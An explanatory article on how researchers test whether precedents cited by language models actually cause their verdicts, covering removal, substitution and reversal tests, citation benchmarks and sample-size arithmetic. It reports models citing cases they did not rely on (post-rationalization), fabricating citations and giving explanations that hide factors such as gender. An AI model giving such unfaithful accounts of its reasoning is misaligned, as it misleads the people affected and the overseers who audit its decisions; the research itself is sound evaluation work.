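# Testing whether cited precedents causally drive a language model's verdict

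## How past cases enter a language model's decision

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Some organisations use language models to decide cases such as refund claims, content-moderation reports and legal questions. They often show the model past cases as well, and it may cite one or more of them as the reason for its decision. A precedent is a past case that the model sees or cites, and the verdict is the model's decision on the new case. Researchers try to find out whether a precedent affected the verdict by changing the precedent and having the model decide again.

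*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided on a refund request written by the researchers. In the request, a customer of Steam, an online shop for computer games, bought a cooperative survival game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. An update has since removed the online co-op mode that the store page advertised. Steam's policy, as the researchers paraphrase it, guarantees a refund for any reason within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play. This customer is an hour over the limit, so the request goes to review, with no guarantee of a refund. The prompt contained the policy, the request and three past cases with much the same complaint, each ending in the line "Decision: APPROVE". The model approved the request and gave a one-sentence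 reason: "as in similar past cases", the loss of the advertised mode was a valid ground for a discretionary refund.

A reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the past cases affected the verdict. The model's stated reason mentions them, but the review rule leaves room to approve when a customer has lost a feature he paid for. The model could have been going to approve on that ground anyway, and mentioned the past cases because they were in the prompt and agreed. The three APPROVE lines may also have decided a close case.

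### The parts of a precedent

A legal precedent contains more than a past case in a refund database. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists five parts of a typical common-law judgment: the facts, the disputed question of law, the court's reasoning about that question, the ruling that resolves it, and the result, meaning which side won. A case stored in a software system has only facts, a recorded outcome (machine-learning papers say "label"), and sometimes reasons. The three Steam cases had a fact sheet and a decision line but no reasons, so the model had no information about which facts had counted.

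A past case's facts and its recorded outcome can also support different verdicts. In one of the Steam cases, the customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. In another, the account had a ban that forfeits the refund, and in the third, the customer had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. The person who wrote these cases read the rules as requiring denial in all three, but the researchers marked them as approved for this run to see how the decision line would change. Showing that the past cases affected the verdict therefore doesn't show whether the effect came from their facts or their recorded outcomes.

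It is also unclear how much a past case should matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority that an earlier decision can have. It has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made give good reason to believe it correct, and practical authority if the decision itself helps to make the law and so binds later courts. Common-law courts follow even decisions that were wrong from the start, until a court with the power to do so overrules them. Yao and colleagues told their model to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts, so the past cases have theoretical authority at most. If the model disregards a past approval that breaks the rules, that should please an operator with this set-up but worry one who wants past decisions to bind.

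A court that faces a binding precedent must either follow it, by applying its ruling to the new facts, or distinguish it, by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. In the encyclopedia's example, a court has ruled that someone who receives trust property in breach of trust, and pays nothing for it, must give it back. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it, but its ruling must retain the factors of the old one, add her reliance on the property, and be consistent with the result of the first case.

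The precedent shaped that second decision even though the outcome is the opposite. Someone testing a model cannot tell whether it followed or ignored a precedent just by checking whether its verdict matches the precedent's outcome.

### Getting the cases into the prompt

When the archive of past cases is large, the cases that the model sees are usually selected by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the archive for documents relevant to the question and places them in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The search often uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then ranks past cases by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings and that of the new case. Older methods such as BM25 rank by shared words instead.

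Either way, the ranking depends on similarity, and two very similar cases can differ in the one fact that decides them. The Steam case with 120 hours of play reads much like the request with three, but the policy treats them very differently. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem in content moderation, where the verdict often depends on rhetoric and fine distinctions that broad similarity of subject doesn't capture.

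The past cases in the Steam experiment were near-copies of the request. The model received them under the heading "Similar past cases (from the database)", as if a lookup tool had just returned them, but no search took place. This makes the experiment a clean test of what a model does with cases once it has them. Yao and colleagues leave the study of naturally retrieved precedents to future work.

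### Reading past cases and counting them

In the Steam set-up, the model receives all the inputs and writes the verdict itself, and nothing in the software makes the verdict depend on the past cases. Other designs enforce this dependence to varying degrees.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) asked whether past decisions guide people and models better than written rules do. The first task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities (r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole), and the correct answer was the moderators' actual decision. The second was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating from one of two groups, either people who had seen toxic posts but not been targeted by them or people who had both seen them and been targeted.

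An embedding search fetched the 15 past cases nearest to the new item. For each case separately, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, received the new item together with the past case and its recorded outcome, and answered "relevant" or "not relevant". Software rather than the model then set the verdict, by taking the most common outcome among the relevant cases and breaking ties in favour of the nearest one.

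This raised accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points in four of the five groups, compared with the same model deciding directly from written rules. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, the gain of 10.6 points was not statistically significant. When people chose the relevant cases, accuracy rose by 16.0 to 23.3 points in the same four groups, though the largest of those gains, in r/Coronavirus, is based on a single batch of ten comments.

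After going through the 15 cases, the human participants also gave their own verdicts, which did not have to follow the cases. In the four groups where the binding count had helped, these free verdicts were not detectably more accurate than those of people who had only the rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, they were 20 points more accurate. People can evidently read past cases, and even mark which ones apply, without deciding by them. Chen and Zhang did not run the free version on the model because they could not fit all the cases into one prompt.

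The binding count also doesn't establish that precedent drove the verdict, because the model could see each past case's outcome while it judged relevance. If the model already favored one verdict on the new comment, it could have marked as relevant only the past cases with that outcome, and the count would then have reflected its existing preference. The procedure doesn't rule this out, and higher accuracy is not evidence against it.

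Lu and colleagues' system for moderating posts on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu does not use a language model in the last step. Their own model first reduces a post to a structured summary that keeps the most suspicious passages word for word. An embedding search then finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000. Each retrieved case counts as one vote for its recorded outcome if its similarity *s* to the new post is at least the case's own threshold τ. The outcome with the most votes becomes the verdict, and ties go to the outcome with the higher average similarity. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator. Every stored case also has a written rationale that auditors can read, but it does not affect the vote.

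Here the verdict depends on recorded outcomes by construction. Lu and colleagues tested this with posts about hostility between men and women. They revised the policy so that 10,000 of 50,000 posts changed label, then updated the library to match without retraining anything. Precision (the share of posts given a label for which that label was correct), averaged over the four risk levels, fell only from 84.6 to 82.9 per cent. For a language model fine-tuned on the task (trained further on labelled examples), it fell from 77.2 to 65.1 per cent.

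A single precedent may still make no difference to the verdict. Suppose that eleven of the sixteen cases vote "high risk" and five vote "mid risk". The verdict depends on the sixteen together, but deleting any one of them would not change it, whichever case the search brings in as a replacement.

### Precedents the model already knows

A precedent can also influence a verdict without appearing in the prompt. What a model learned in training is called its parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge may well include Steam's real refund policy and, for a legal question, the better-known court decisions. Deleting such a case from the prompt does not remove it from the model, so an unchanged verdict may only mean that the model had already learned the case in training. Yao and colleagues ran part of their study on the policies of six fictional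 organisations, which no model could have learned in training. The models could still draw on a general sense of what refund desks tend to grant.

*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that AI developers set up internal courts to rule on hard cases and publish their reasons. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution describing the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, but much of the wording is open, such as how much evidence is "overwhelming". The courts' rulings would supply training examples for the next model and also form a live collection that models consult as they work. The proposal has no experiment behind it. If a model cited such a ruling, it could have drawn on the collection, its training or both, and removing the ruling from the prompt would test only the collection's influence.

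### Changing a precedent and deciding again

A verdict depends counterfactually on a precedent if the verdict would have been different had the precedent been absent or different. Testing for this dependence requires an intervention, in which an experimenter changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. Observation isn't enough because similar cases tend to deserve similar verdicts, so a model's approvals will appear alongside past approvals even if the model doesn't use them.

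Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, apply this approach to legal questions. They keep the facts of a case unchanged and swap the legal authority in question for an unrelated one or, in one task, replace the name of the cited court decision with the placeholder "Doe v. Roe". Such edits can reveal when a model names an authority correctly but gives a verdict that does not depend on it. In the Steam request, by contrast, the verdict did change when Yao and colleagues edited the three decision lines.

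Most of the research relies on one of these edits:

- In a removal test the experimenter deletes a precedent from the prompt and runs the case again.
- In a substitution test the experimenter replaces the precedent, or only its name, with another.
- In a contradiction test the experimenter reverses the precedent's outcome or holding.

A single changed verdict after such an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused the change, since the same prompt can yield different verdicts. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software draws a token at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Yao and colleagues set it to 1.0 in all their runs, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model approves a request with probability *p*, two runs of the same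 prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18 per cent for *p* = 0.9 and 50 per cent for *p* = 0.5. In one of Yao and colleagues' experiments on close calls, repeating the run changed 14.7 per cent of decisions.

In close cases, a precedent can most easily change the verdict, but chance also changes it most often. Experimenters therefore run each version of the prompt several times and compare how often each verdict appears. Yao and colleagues, for example, ran each version of the Steam request six times. Experimenters can also make an edit that shouldn't matter and measure how often the verdict changes anyway, as Sadhu and colleagues did by rewording the question without changing its meaning. The voting system of Lu and colleagues largely avoids this problem because, once the summary of a post is fixed, the same library always returns the same verdict.

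## The view that a cited case need only support the verdict

On one view, a cited case must support the verdict but need not have influenced it. A judge cites earlier cases to show that the law permits or requires her result, and a citation is sound if the case supports that result, however she came to favour it. The same would apply to a language model, so using edits and repeated runs to test whether a cited case affected its verdict would not be worthwhile.

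This standard is strict enough to show a flaw in the model's reason for approving the Steam refund. On the researchers' reading, the policy required denial in each of the three "similar past cases", so those mistaken approvals do little to justify another. A reader can see this by opening the cases, without running the model again.

### Justification and discovery

Legal theorists use the word *discovery* for the way a judge actually reaches a decision, and *justification* for the way she defends it in public. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science. In mathematics, for example, a proof is no less valid because its author first guessed the theorem from a sketch. Richard Wasserstrom made the distinction important in debates about judging with his book *The Judicial Decision*, which Harvey reviewed in *Wasserstrom* (1962). Formalists held that judges derive their decisions from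 legal rules, and the American legal realists answered that judges often begin with a hunch and look for the law afterwards. Wasserstrom's distinction allows both to be partly right, because the hunch is part of discovery, and a decision that began as a hunch can still have a sound justification.

In *Trial by Internet*, Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022) imagine a judge who cites cases that did not lead her to her view. She reads the submissions in a contract dispute and forms the preliminary view that no contract existed. To write her opinion, she then looks up some earlier decisions from the defendant's brief, confirms that they resemble the case before her, and cites them. If they are on point, though, the losing party can't complain that they fail to justify the result. He can read them himself and argue on appeal that they differ from his case.

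The practical argument for the view is that people outside the system can apply it. A customer who loses a refund claim can read the precedent and the policy, but she cannot delete the precedent from the company's prompt and run the model again. Asking how a decision was reached doesn't work well even with cooperative humans. Thompson and colleagues point to psychological research suggesting that people have unreliable access to their own thinking, which makes judges' accounts of their own reasoning poor evidence. If courts had to cite the true causes of their decisions, they would have trouble showing that they had done so.

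### An experiment on judges and Wikipedia

Thompson and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment on what leads judges to cite a case. In early 2019, only nine Irish Supreme Court decisions had Wikipedia articles. The researchers sorted 154 other decisions into pairs from the same year and area of law with similar citation histories. They and their law students then wrote an article on each decision, with one author writing both articles in a pair. They put a random half of the articles (77) online and kept the other half unpublished as a comparison group.

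Publishing a Wikipedia article about a decision raised citations to it by 0.064 a month, or 39 per cent of the average before the experiment. MIT News' *Study finds Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* puts the increase at more than 20 per cent. Nearly all of the increase came from the High Court, which hears cases first and has the heaviest caseload. The wording of judgments also became more similar to that of the articles, even after the researchers removed passages that the articles had quoted from the decisions.

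So students' summaries affected which precedents judges cited and how they described them. A citation normally names only the Supreme Court decision, so a reader can't tell whether a Wikipedia article influenced the judge's choice to cite it. The experiment doesn't show how often judges left this influence unmentioned, because neither measure records whether a judgment mentioned Wikipedia. The researchers also didn't measure whether the summaries changed who won any case.

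The evidence about who read the articles is also weaker than the evidence that the articles affected citations. Thompson and colleagues think the readers were judges or their clerks. If only the lawyers had used Wikipedia, they argue, both sides would have found cases there, and judges would have cited more of these decisions negatively (to distinguish them or decline to follow them) as well as positively. Positive citations rose by 0.023 a month, while negative ones did not detectably rise. But only 2 per cent of all the citations were negative. With an average of about 0.16 citations a month, even doubling the negative ones would add only about 0.003, which would be hard to detect. The researchers call their direct test of the difference conclusive, but its p-value was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

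Thompson and colleagues regard this as a failing in the courts. A litigant could write the article on a precedent, and the judge would then check the litigant's argument against the litigant's own summary. Someone who holds the support view can reply that the judge should read the cited decision, since its text would show whether the precedent had been misdescribed. But checking the cited decisions won't reveal a better precedent that the judge never came across.

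### How researchers measure support

*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, checks whether the cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the particular claim rather than merely sharing its topic.

Even the first part is hard, because no free database holds every US decision. The test set in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) included 132 correct citations that returned no results from CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 per cent of them as errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore counts a legal citation with no match in CourtListener as unverifiable rather than fabricated.

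For the third part, researchers often use natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text *entails* another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. A trained model scores each pair of source and statement. Suppose a past case records that a shop refunded a customer because it had removed an advertised feature. This entails "the shop has given a refund for a removed feature" but not "the shop must refund everyone who loses a feature", although the subject is the same.

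Two measures are calculated from these judgments. Suppose a model defends a verdict with four statements and attaches five citations to them. Three of the five sources entail the statements they are attached to, and together those three support two of the four statements.

- Citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement, is 3/5, or 60 per cent.
- Citation recall, the share of statements that have support, is 2/4, or 50 per cent.
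- The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 55 per cent.

Nothing in the arithmetic depends on what the model would have decided without the five sources.

### What the legal benchmarks find

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CitaLaw*, applied entailment scoring to precedents in Chinese law. For 500 questions from the national legal qualification exam, their system retrieved up to three precedents per answer from a large collection. Some of these were question-and-answer pairs rather than court cases. In one set-up the model had the retrieved documents in its prompt, and in another it answered from memory. In both, separate software then attached the most similar precedent to each sentence of the finished answer that had legal content. A legal language model scored how far the precedent entailed the sentence on three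 points: the circumstances, the illegal act and the legal decision. On a sample of 50 questions, its scores agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Qwen2, a small open model, scored 67.8, 69.5 and 70.0 out of 100 on the three points with the documents in its prompt, and 68.0, 70.3 and 69.7 when answering from memory. The precedents cannot have influenced the answers from memory unless they were in the model's training data, yet the citations in those answers looked just as well supported. The measure may be insensitive, since all fifteen combinations of model and method scored between 66.3 and 69.5 on circumstances. Even so, nobody could use these scores to identify the faithful citations, those whose source also affected the statement.

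Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested whether 21 models could name the right authorities without a search tool. They described the legal problem in each of 1,000 US opinions and compared the model's citations with the court's. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, had an F1 score of 6.8 out of 100. The scoring is strict, because a citation must have the right volume and page, and a real, relevant case counts as wrong if the court did not cite it. The low scores therefore reflect poor recall of particular lists more than a lack of support. More worryingly, the models seldom abstained. For 20 of the 21, more than 94 per cent of low-scoring answers on the authority-finding tasks still named a specific case.

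The models did much better when Chen and colleagues gave them a cited case and asked them to say whether it was the right authority and correct it if it wasn't. These scores are weak evidence that models can check citations they can't produce. A very small model, a DeepSeek distillation with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 90.8 on this task, against 70.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had scored only 0.06 on naming authorities, so it probably didn't reach 90.8 by knowing the cases.

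Liu and colleagues give a better idea of how well checking works, because their models could search for the sources. They planted errors in excerpts from US appellate briefs, including invented cases, wrong page references, altered quotations and misstated holdings. GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 62.8 per cent of the errors, and 76.1 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 had the most trouble with page references, partly because free archives often lack the official page numbers.

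The support view relies on readers to check the citations, and many don't. Liu and colleagues count over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Citation errors haven't fallen steadily with newer models either. On the same 92 drafting prompts, GPT-4o releases from mid-2024 invented or mismatched as few as 1.23 per cent of their citations, while the later GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.57 per cent.

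### What a supporting citation can promise

If the cited case supports the verdict, the reader can judge whether the verdict is defensible, but the opposite verdict might have had support too. In *CourtReasoner*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) told AI research tools which side to argue in US appeals, and had lawyers and paralegals grade the resulting legal analysis. On a scale from 0 to 4, the citations of GPT-4o Deep Research averaged 3.33 for relevance when it argued for the side that had won in court, and 2.42 when it argued for the side that had lost. The losing side was harder to support, but the tool could often find something relevant to cite. When respectable precedents support both verdicts, a citation tells the reader little about why the model chose one.

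A cited case's support for a verdict also doesn't predict what the model will do when the precedent changes. A higher court may overrule the case, or a company may decide that an old refund was a mistake and remove it from its records. Anyone who knows of the change can see that the justification no longer holds. (Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener has no information on whether a case is still good law.) But if the same request comes in the next day, the model might deny it, or approve it again and cite something else. The old case supported the old verdict equally well in both scenarios.

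An auditor may not need that prediction. When she reviews last month's refunds, she has to decide which decisions can stand, and she reopens any file where the cited case doesn't support the verdict. Whether the model would have approved the refund without the case doesn't affect whether the customer was owed the money. Appeal courts work in much the same way, reviewing the reasons they are given.

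For an auditor reviewing individual verdicts, it seems enough that the cited case supports the verdict, at least where the rules leave only one defensible answer. But where refunds are discretionary, a model could favour some customers for an indefensible reason, such as the way they write, and still cite a sound precedent for every approval and denial. Every file would pass review, and though the auditor might catch the pattern by comparing customers with similar claims, she couldn't catch it from the citations alone. An operator also can't use citation checks to predict which verdicts will change if she removes a hundred old cases from the archive.

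## The view that the verdict must depend on the cited case

To predict that, she would need to know which verdicts depended on which cases. On a stricter view of citation, she should be able to learn this from the citations, because a cited case explains a verdict only if it helped cause it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation:

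- The cited document is one that a search retrieved and placed in the prompt.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

Wallat and colleagues were writing about question answering with ordinary documents, but their three conditions, all of which must hold, also apply here if one reads "precedent" for "document" and "verdict" for "statement". A past refund for a broken console might make a model more generous about a late parcel, but citing the console case wouldn't be faithful, because it doesn't support a refund for the parcel. Citing a precedent that the model only remembers from training wouldn't be faithful either, however much it shaped the verdict. They think that a model answering from memory should cite itself or cite nothing.

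Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document. It may instead have produced the answer from its training and then cited a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same either way, so a reader can't tell which happened.

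In some systems, separate software adds the citations after the model has answered, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Chinese law. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, though a document in the prompt may still have affected the answer.

The argument for the third condition is that readers assume a cited case affected the verdict. Suppose a model denies a customer's refund claim and cites a past denial. She will reasonably think that she would have had a better chance if the past case had gone the other way, and she may spend her whole appeal arguing that her claim is different. If the model would have denied her claim however the past case was decided, she is mistaken. Her argument might still persuade a human reviewer who takes the cited reasons at face value, but it is unlikely to succeed if the same model decides the appeal.

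How much influence is enough? Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is abstract and that no single test settles it. They propose two things that should be true of any faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it by another route, such as a different document or its own memory. And adding irrelevant documents shouldn't change what the model cites, as long as the answer stays the same. (They tested this second condition, by planting statements in documents that didn't support them.)

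Under the first condition, a verdict that survives the alteration can still pass if the model reached it in a different way, which can't be determined from outputs alone. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a compliance ruling that cites paragraph 7 of a document is validly attributed only if removing paragraph 7 changes the ruling. The two standards give different results whenever another source, or the model's own knowledge, would have produced the same verdict.

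### Removing the case

In a removal test, the experimenter runs the new case with all the precedents and notes the verdict and which precedent the model cites. She then deletes that precedent without changing the rest of the prompt and runs the new version several times.

Write *x* for the new case together with the rules and instructions, *C* for the set of precedents in the prompt, *c* for the cited one and *v* for the verdict. P(*v* | *x*, *C*) is the probability that the model gives verdict *v* when it sees *x* and *C*. Then:

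effect of removing *c* = P(*v* | *x*, *C*) − P(*v* | *x*, *C* without *c*)

If the model approves 90 per cent of the time with the case and 60 per cent without it, the case's effect is 0.3. *The Deterministic Horizon* uses the same formula for documents and calls the result a total effect, because removing a document also changes how the model distributes its attention over the remaining text.

A clear drop in the verdict's probability means that some part of the case, as it appeared in that prompt, made the verdict more likely. If the probability doesn't change, the model could reach the verdict without the case. It may have ignored the case, or used it while having other grounds that were enough.

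With a large archive, the experimenter also has to decide whether to rerun the search after removing a case. Without a new search, she learns what the case contributed to that particular prompt. If she reruns it, another case takes the removed one's place, and she learns what would happen if the company deleted the case from its records. An operator who plans to delete a hundred old cases needs the second result.

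The experimenter can also test whether the cited cases are enough by themselves. She keeps only the cited cases, *K*, deletes the others and estimates P(*v* | *x*, *K*). If this is close to P(*v* | *x*, *C*), the probability with every case included, the cited cases are sufficient for the verdict. She should also run the prompt with no precedents. If the model approves 90 per cent of the time with every case, 90 per cent with only the cited ones and 30 per cent with none, then the cited cases can account for the verdict. If it also approves 90 per cent of the time with none, the result for *K* doesn't show whether the cited cases had any effect.

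### Replacing the case

A substitution test replaces one precedent with another while keeping the number and order of precedents fixed. The experimenter can also keep the length fixed by choosing a replacement as long as the original. If the verdict changes, it depended on which case was in that position. The change could come from removing the old case or adding the new one, so the result is easier to interpret when the replacement is irrelevant to the claim than when it supports the opposite verdict.

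An unchanged verdict means little unless the replacement should have changed it. Sadhu and colleagues asked models whether a set of facts violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, then asked about another article on the same facts. If the right answer is "no violation" both times, giving the same verdict twice is correct. The researchers therefore repeated the test on cases where the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles, so that a model that followed the article had to change its verdict.

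Replacing only the precedent's name tests the effect of the name alone, but even a careful lawyer might not change her mind if the passage still contained everything she needed. Sadhu and colleagues accept that when the verdict doesn't change, the name may have been redundant, and that their test can't distinguish this from a model ignoring the precedent.

### Reversing the case

In a contradiction test, the experimenter changes "Decision: APPROVE" to "Decision: DENY" in one cited precedent and leaves the facts, the other precedents and the new request unchanged. If the model's verdict also reverses, the model used the cited outcome. If the verdict stays the same, the model may not have used the case at all, or it may have processed the altered case but not followed it.

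Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a version of this test with ordinary documents in *Cited but Unused*. They gave small open models factual questions with retrieved passages, and looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They then replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original value, it had answered from memory. They discarded answers that contained both values or neither.

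It is hard to remove every trace of the original answer when editing a cited text. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read about 2029 in a passage still headed "2016 Summer Olympics". Of the answers they had classed as coming from memory, between 31 and 95 per cent, depending on the model, had the true value still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. Similarly, when a precedent is edited, the old outcome may survive in the reasons or in a one-line summary such as "customer refunded for late delivery".

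The edit also has to be believable. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory rather than from the passage in 4.6 per cent of decided cases when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and in 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. About a quarter of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, contained the value in the passage, the value from memory and a warning that the source looked wrong. A precedent that ends in "DENY" after two paragraphs of reasons for approval could well produce the same warning.

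### When removal and reversal disagree

In an invented example, a shop's policy allows refunds for late parcels "where reasonable", and a customer's parcel arrived nine days late. The prompt includes one past case, in which the shop refunded a customer whose parcel was eight days late. The model approves the refund and cites that case. The experimenter then runs each version of the prompt 100 times.

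| Version of the prompt | APPROVE verdicts in 100 runs | Chance that a run disagrees with an unedited run |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96 | 8% |
| Past case removed | 93 | 10% |
| Past case reversed to DENY | 22 | 76% |

The approval rate is 0.96 with the past case and 0.93 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 runs. Reversing the past case's outcome to a denial lowers the approval rate by 0.74, so the model usually denies. It may approve without the case because it learned in training that shops tend to refund late parcels.

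The citation fails the standard in *The Deterministic Horizon* because removing the case does not change the verdict. But a customer who thought "if that case had gone the other way, I'd probably have lost" would be right.

A similar pattern appears in Abbas and colleagues' data. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of its answers without any passages, so removing the passages would have made little difference. But when the passages contradicted those answers, the model gave the false value in 191 of the 220 cases.

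They also compared the two approaches by checking whether removal scores could identify the answers that the contradiction test had classed as coming from memory. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more memory-like than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time gave AUROCs between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. A score for whether the cited passages were necessary averaged 0.594, and one for whether they were sufficient averaged 0.674.

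Abbas and colleagues attribute the low scores to a difference between the tests: deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer, while contradicting it forces the model to choose between two. But the comparison treats the contradiction test as the truth, so the low scores show that the two tests measure different things, not that removal is the worse test.

Reversal can also overstate how much a precedent influenced the original verdict. Suppose a model follows its own standard of fairness unless a past case conflicts with it. Reversing the case will then change the verdict, even though the model would have reached the original verdict without that case. The operator who wants to delete old cases needs the removal effect, which is small here, while the reversal effect is closer to what the customer preparing an appeal wants to know.

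### Separating the precedent's effect from everything else

Any edit to a prompt also changes things the experimenter isn't interested in, and the same prompt can give different verdicts on different runs. She needs comparison runs to account for both effects.

The experimenter should start by using one run to choose the verdict and cited case to study, then estimate both probabilities in the formula from fresh runs. Otherwise she may mistake random variation for an effect of the case. A model might approve a certain claim 60 per cent of the time, whatever precedents it sees. If she takes only the runs in which it approved and cited case *c*, deletes *c* and runs each one again, 40 per cent of the verdicts will change to DENY. The deletion doesn't cause these changes. The same share would change if she reran the unedited prompt, because she selected only approvals.

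Rewording the prompt gives a second baseline, which measures how easily any edit changes the verdict. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded their question, between 13.8 and 23.3 per cent of verdicts changed, depending on the model. If removing the cited case changed 20 per cent of those models' verdicts, the effect would be hard to distinguish from that of rewording.

Deleting a precedent also shortens the prompt and moves the later cases up. To control for this, the experimenter can replace the precedent with neutral text of the same length. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a similar control for ordinary documents. Llama-3.1-8B received each question twice, once with a short document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document, made up of factual sentences with the same structure and with subjects and objects of the same length in tokens.

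Neutral text is hard to find for a legal question. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the authority with a made-up one with no legal standing, and between 10.0 and 51.7 per cent of verdicts changed. "No violation" is a reasonable verdict when the provision doesn't exist, so some of those changes may be sensible responses to the made-up authority.

A further control is to remove a precedent that the model did not cite:

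gap = average effect of removing a cited case − average effect of removing an uncited case

If removing a cited case lowers the probability of the verdict by 0.20 and removing an uncited one lowers it by 0.18, the precedents clearly affect the verdict, but the citations barely help identify which ones do. A large gap between the two drops would support relying on the citations, provided the uncited case resembles the cited one in length, recorded outcome, similarity to the new claim and position in the prompt. Otherwise the gap may only reflect the model's tendency to both cite and follow whichever case comes first.

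### How many cases the test needs

Suppose that removing the cited case changes 30 per cent of verdicts and rewording the prompt changes 15 per cent, which is close to what Sadhu and colleagues found for four of their five models. The experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If she uses different cases for the two conditions, the standard approximation for the number of cases in each is:

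*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With *p*₁ = 0.30 and *p*₂ = 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3375 / 0.0225, or about 118 cases per condition.

With 30 cases per condition, she would detect the same difference only about 29 per cent of the time. Sadhu and colleagues used 30 cases for each model and comparison. Several of their confidence intervals are at least 20 percentage points wide, and they report that most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

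Applying both edits to the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, if the verdicts that change under one edit tend to change under the other. If every verdict that changes after rewording also changes after removal, about 50 cases would be enough. Repeated runs can't replace additional cases, because running one refund claim 118 times gives a good estimate for that claim but no information about how the model treats other people's claims.

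### From precedents to any part of the prompt

A precedent is only one of the things that can influence a verdict. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to every part of a question that an explanation might mention. They call these parts concepts, which can be as broad as a job applicant's age or a patient's vital signs.

In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to choose the better-qualified of two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 runs, and its explanations mentioned age, skills and traits but never gender. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. The swap showed that gender affected the choice, which the explanations had not revealed. The same method would help the auditor who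 suspects that a model favours customers who write in a certain way, because she could change the style of a claim while keeping the facts and precedents the same.

First, another language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced. The model under test then answers each version 50 times. Finally, the researchers compare how much each concept affected the answers with how often the model's explanations implied that it did.

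They measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence is 0.04 when the probability of approval falls from 90 to 80 per cent, and 0.51 when it falls from 90 to 50 per cent. Unlike the simple difference used for removal, it is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish a precedent that favoured approval from one that counted against it. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate, they also use a statistical model to pool information from similar concepts in other questions.

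The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much a concept affects a model's answers and how often the model mentions it, so a score near 1 indicates high faithfulness. On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty is large. For GPT-4o on the medical questions, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.65. All three models are from 2024 or earlier.

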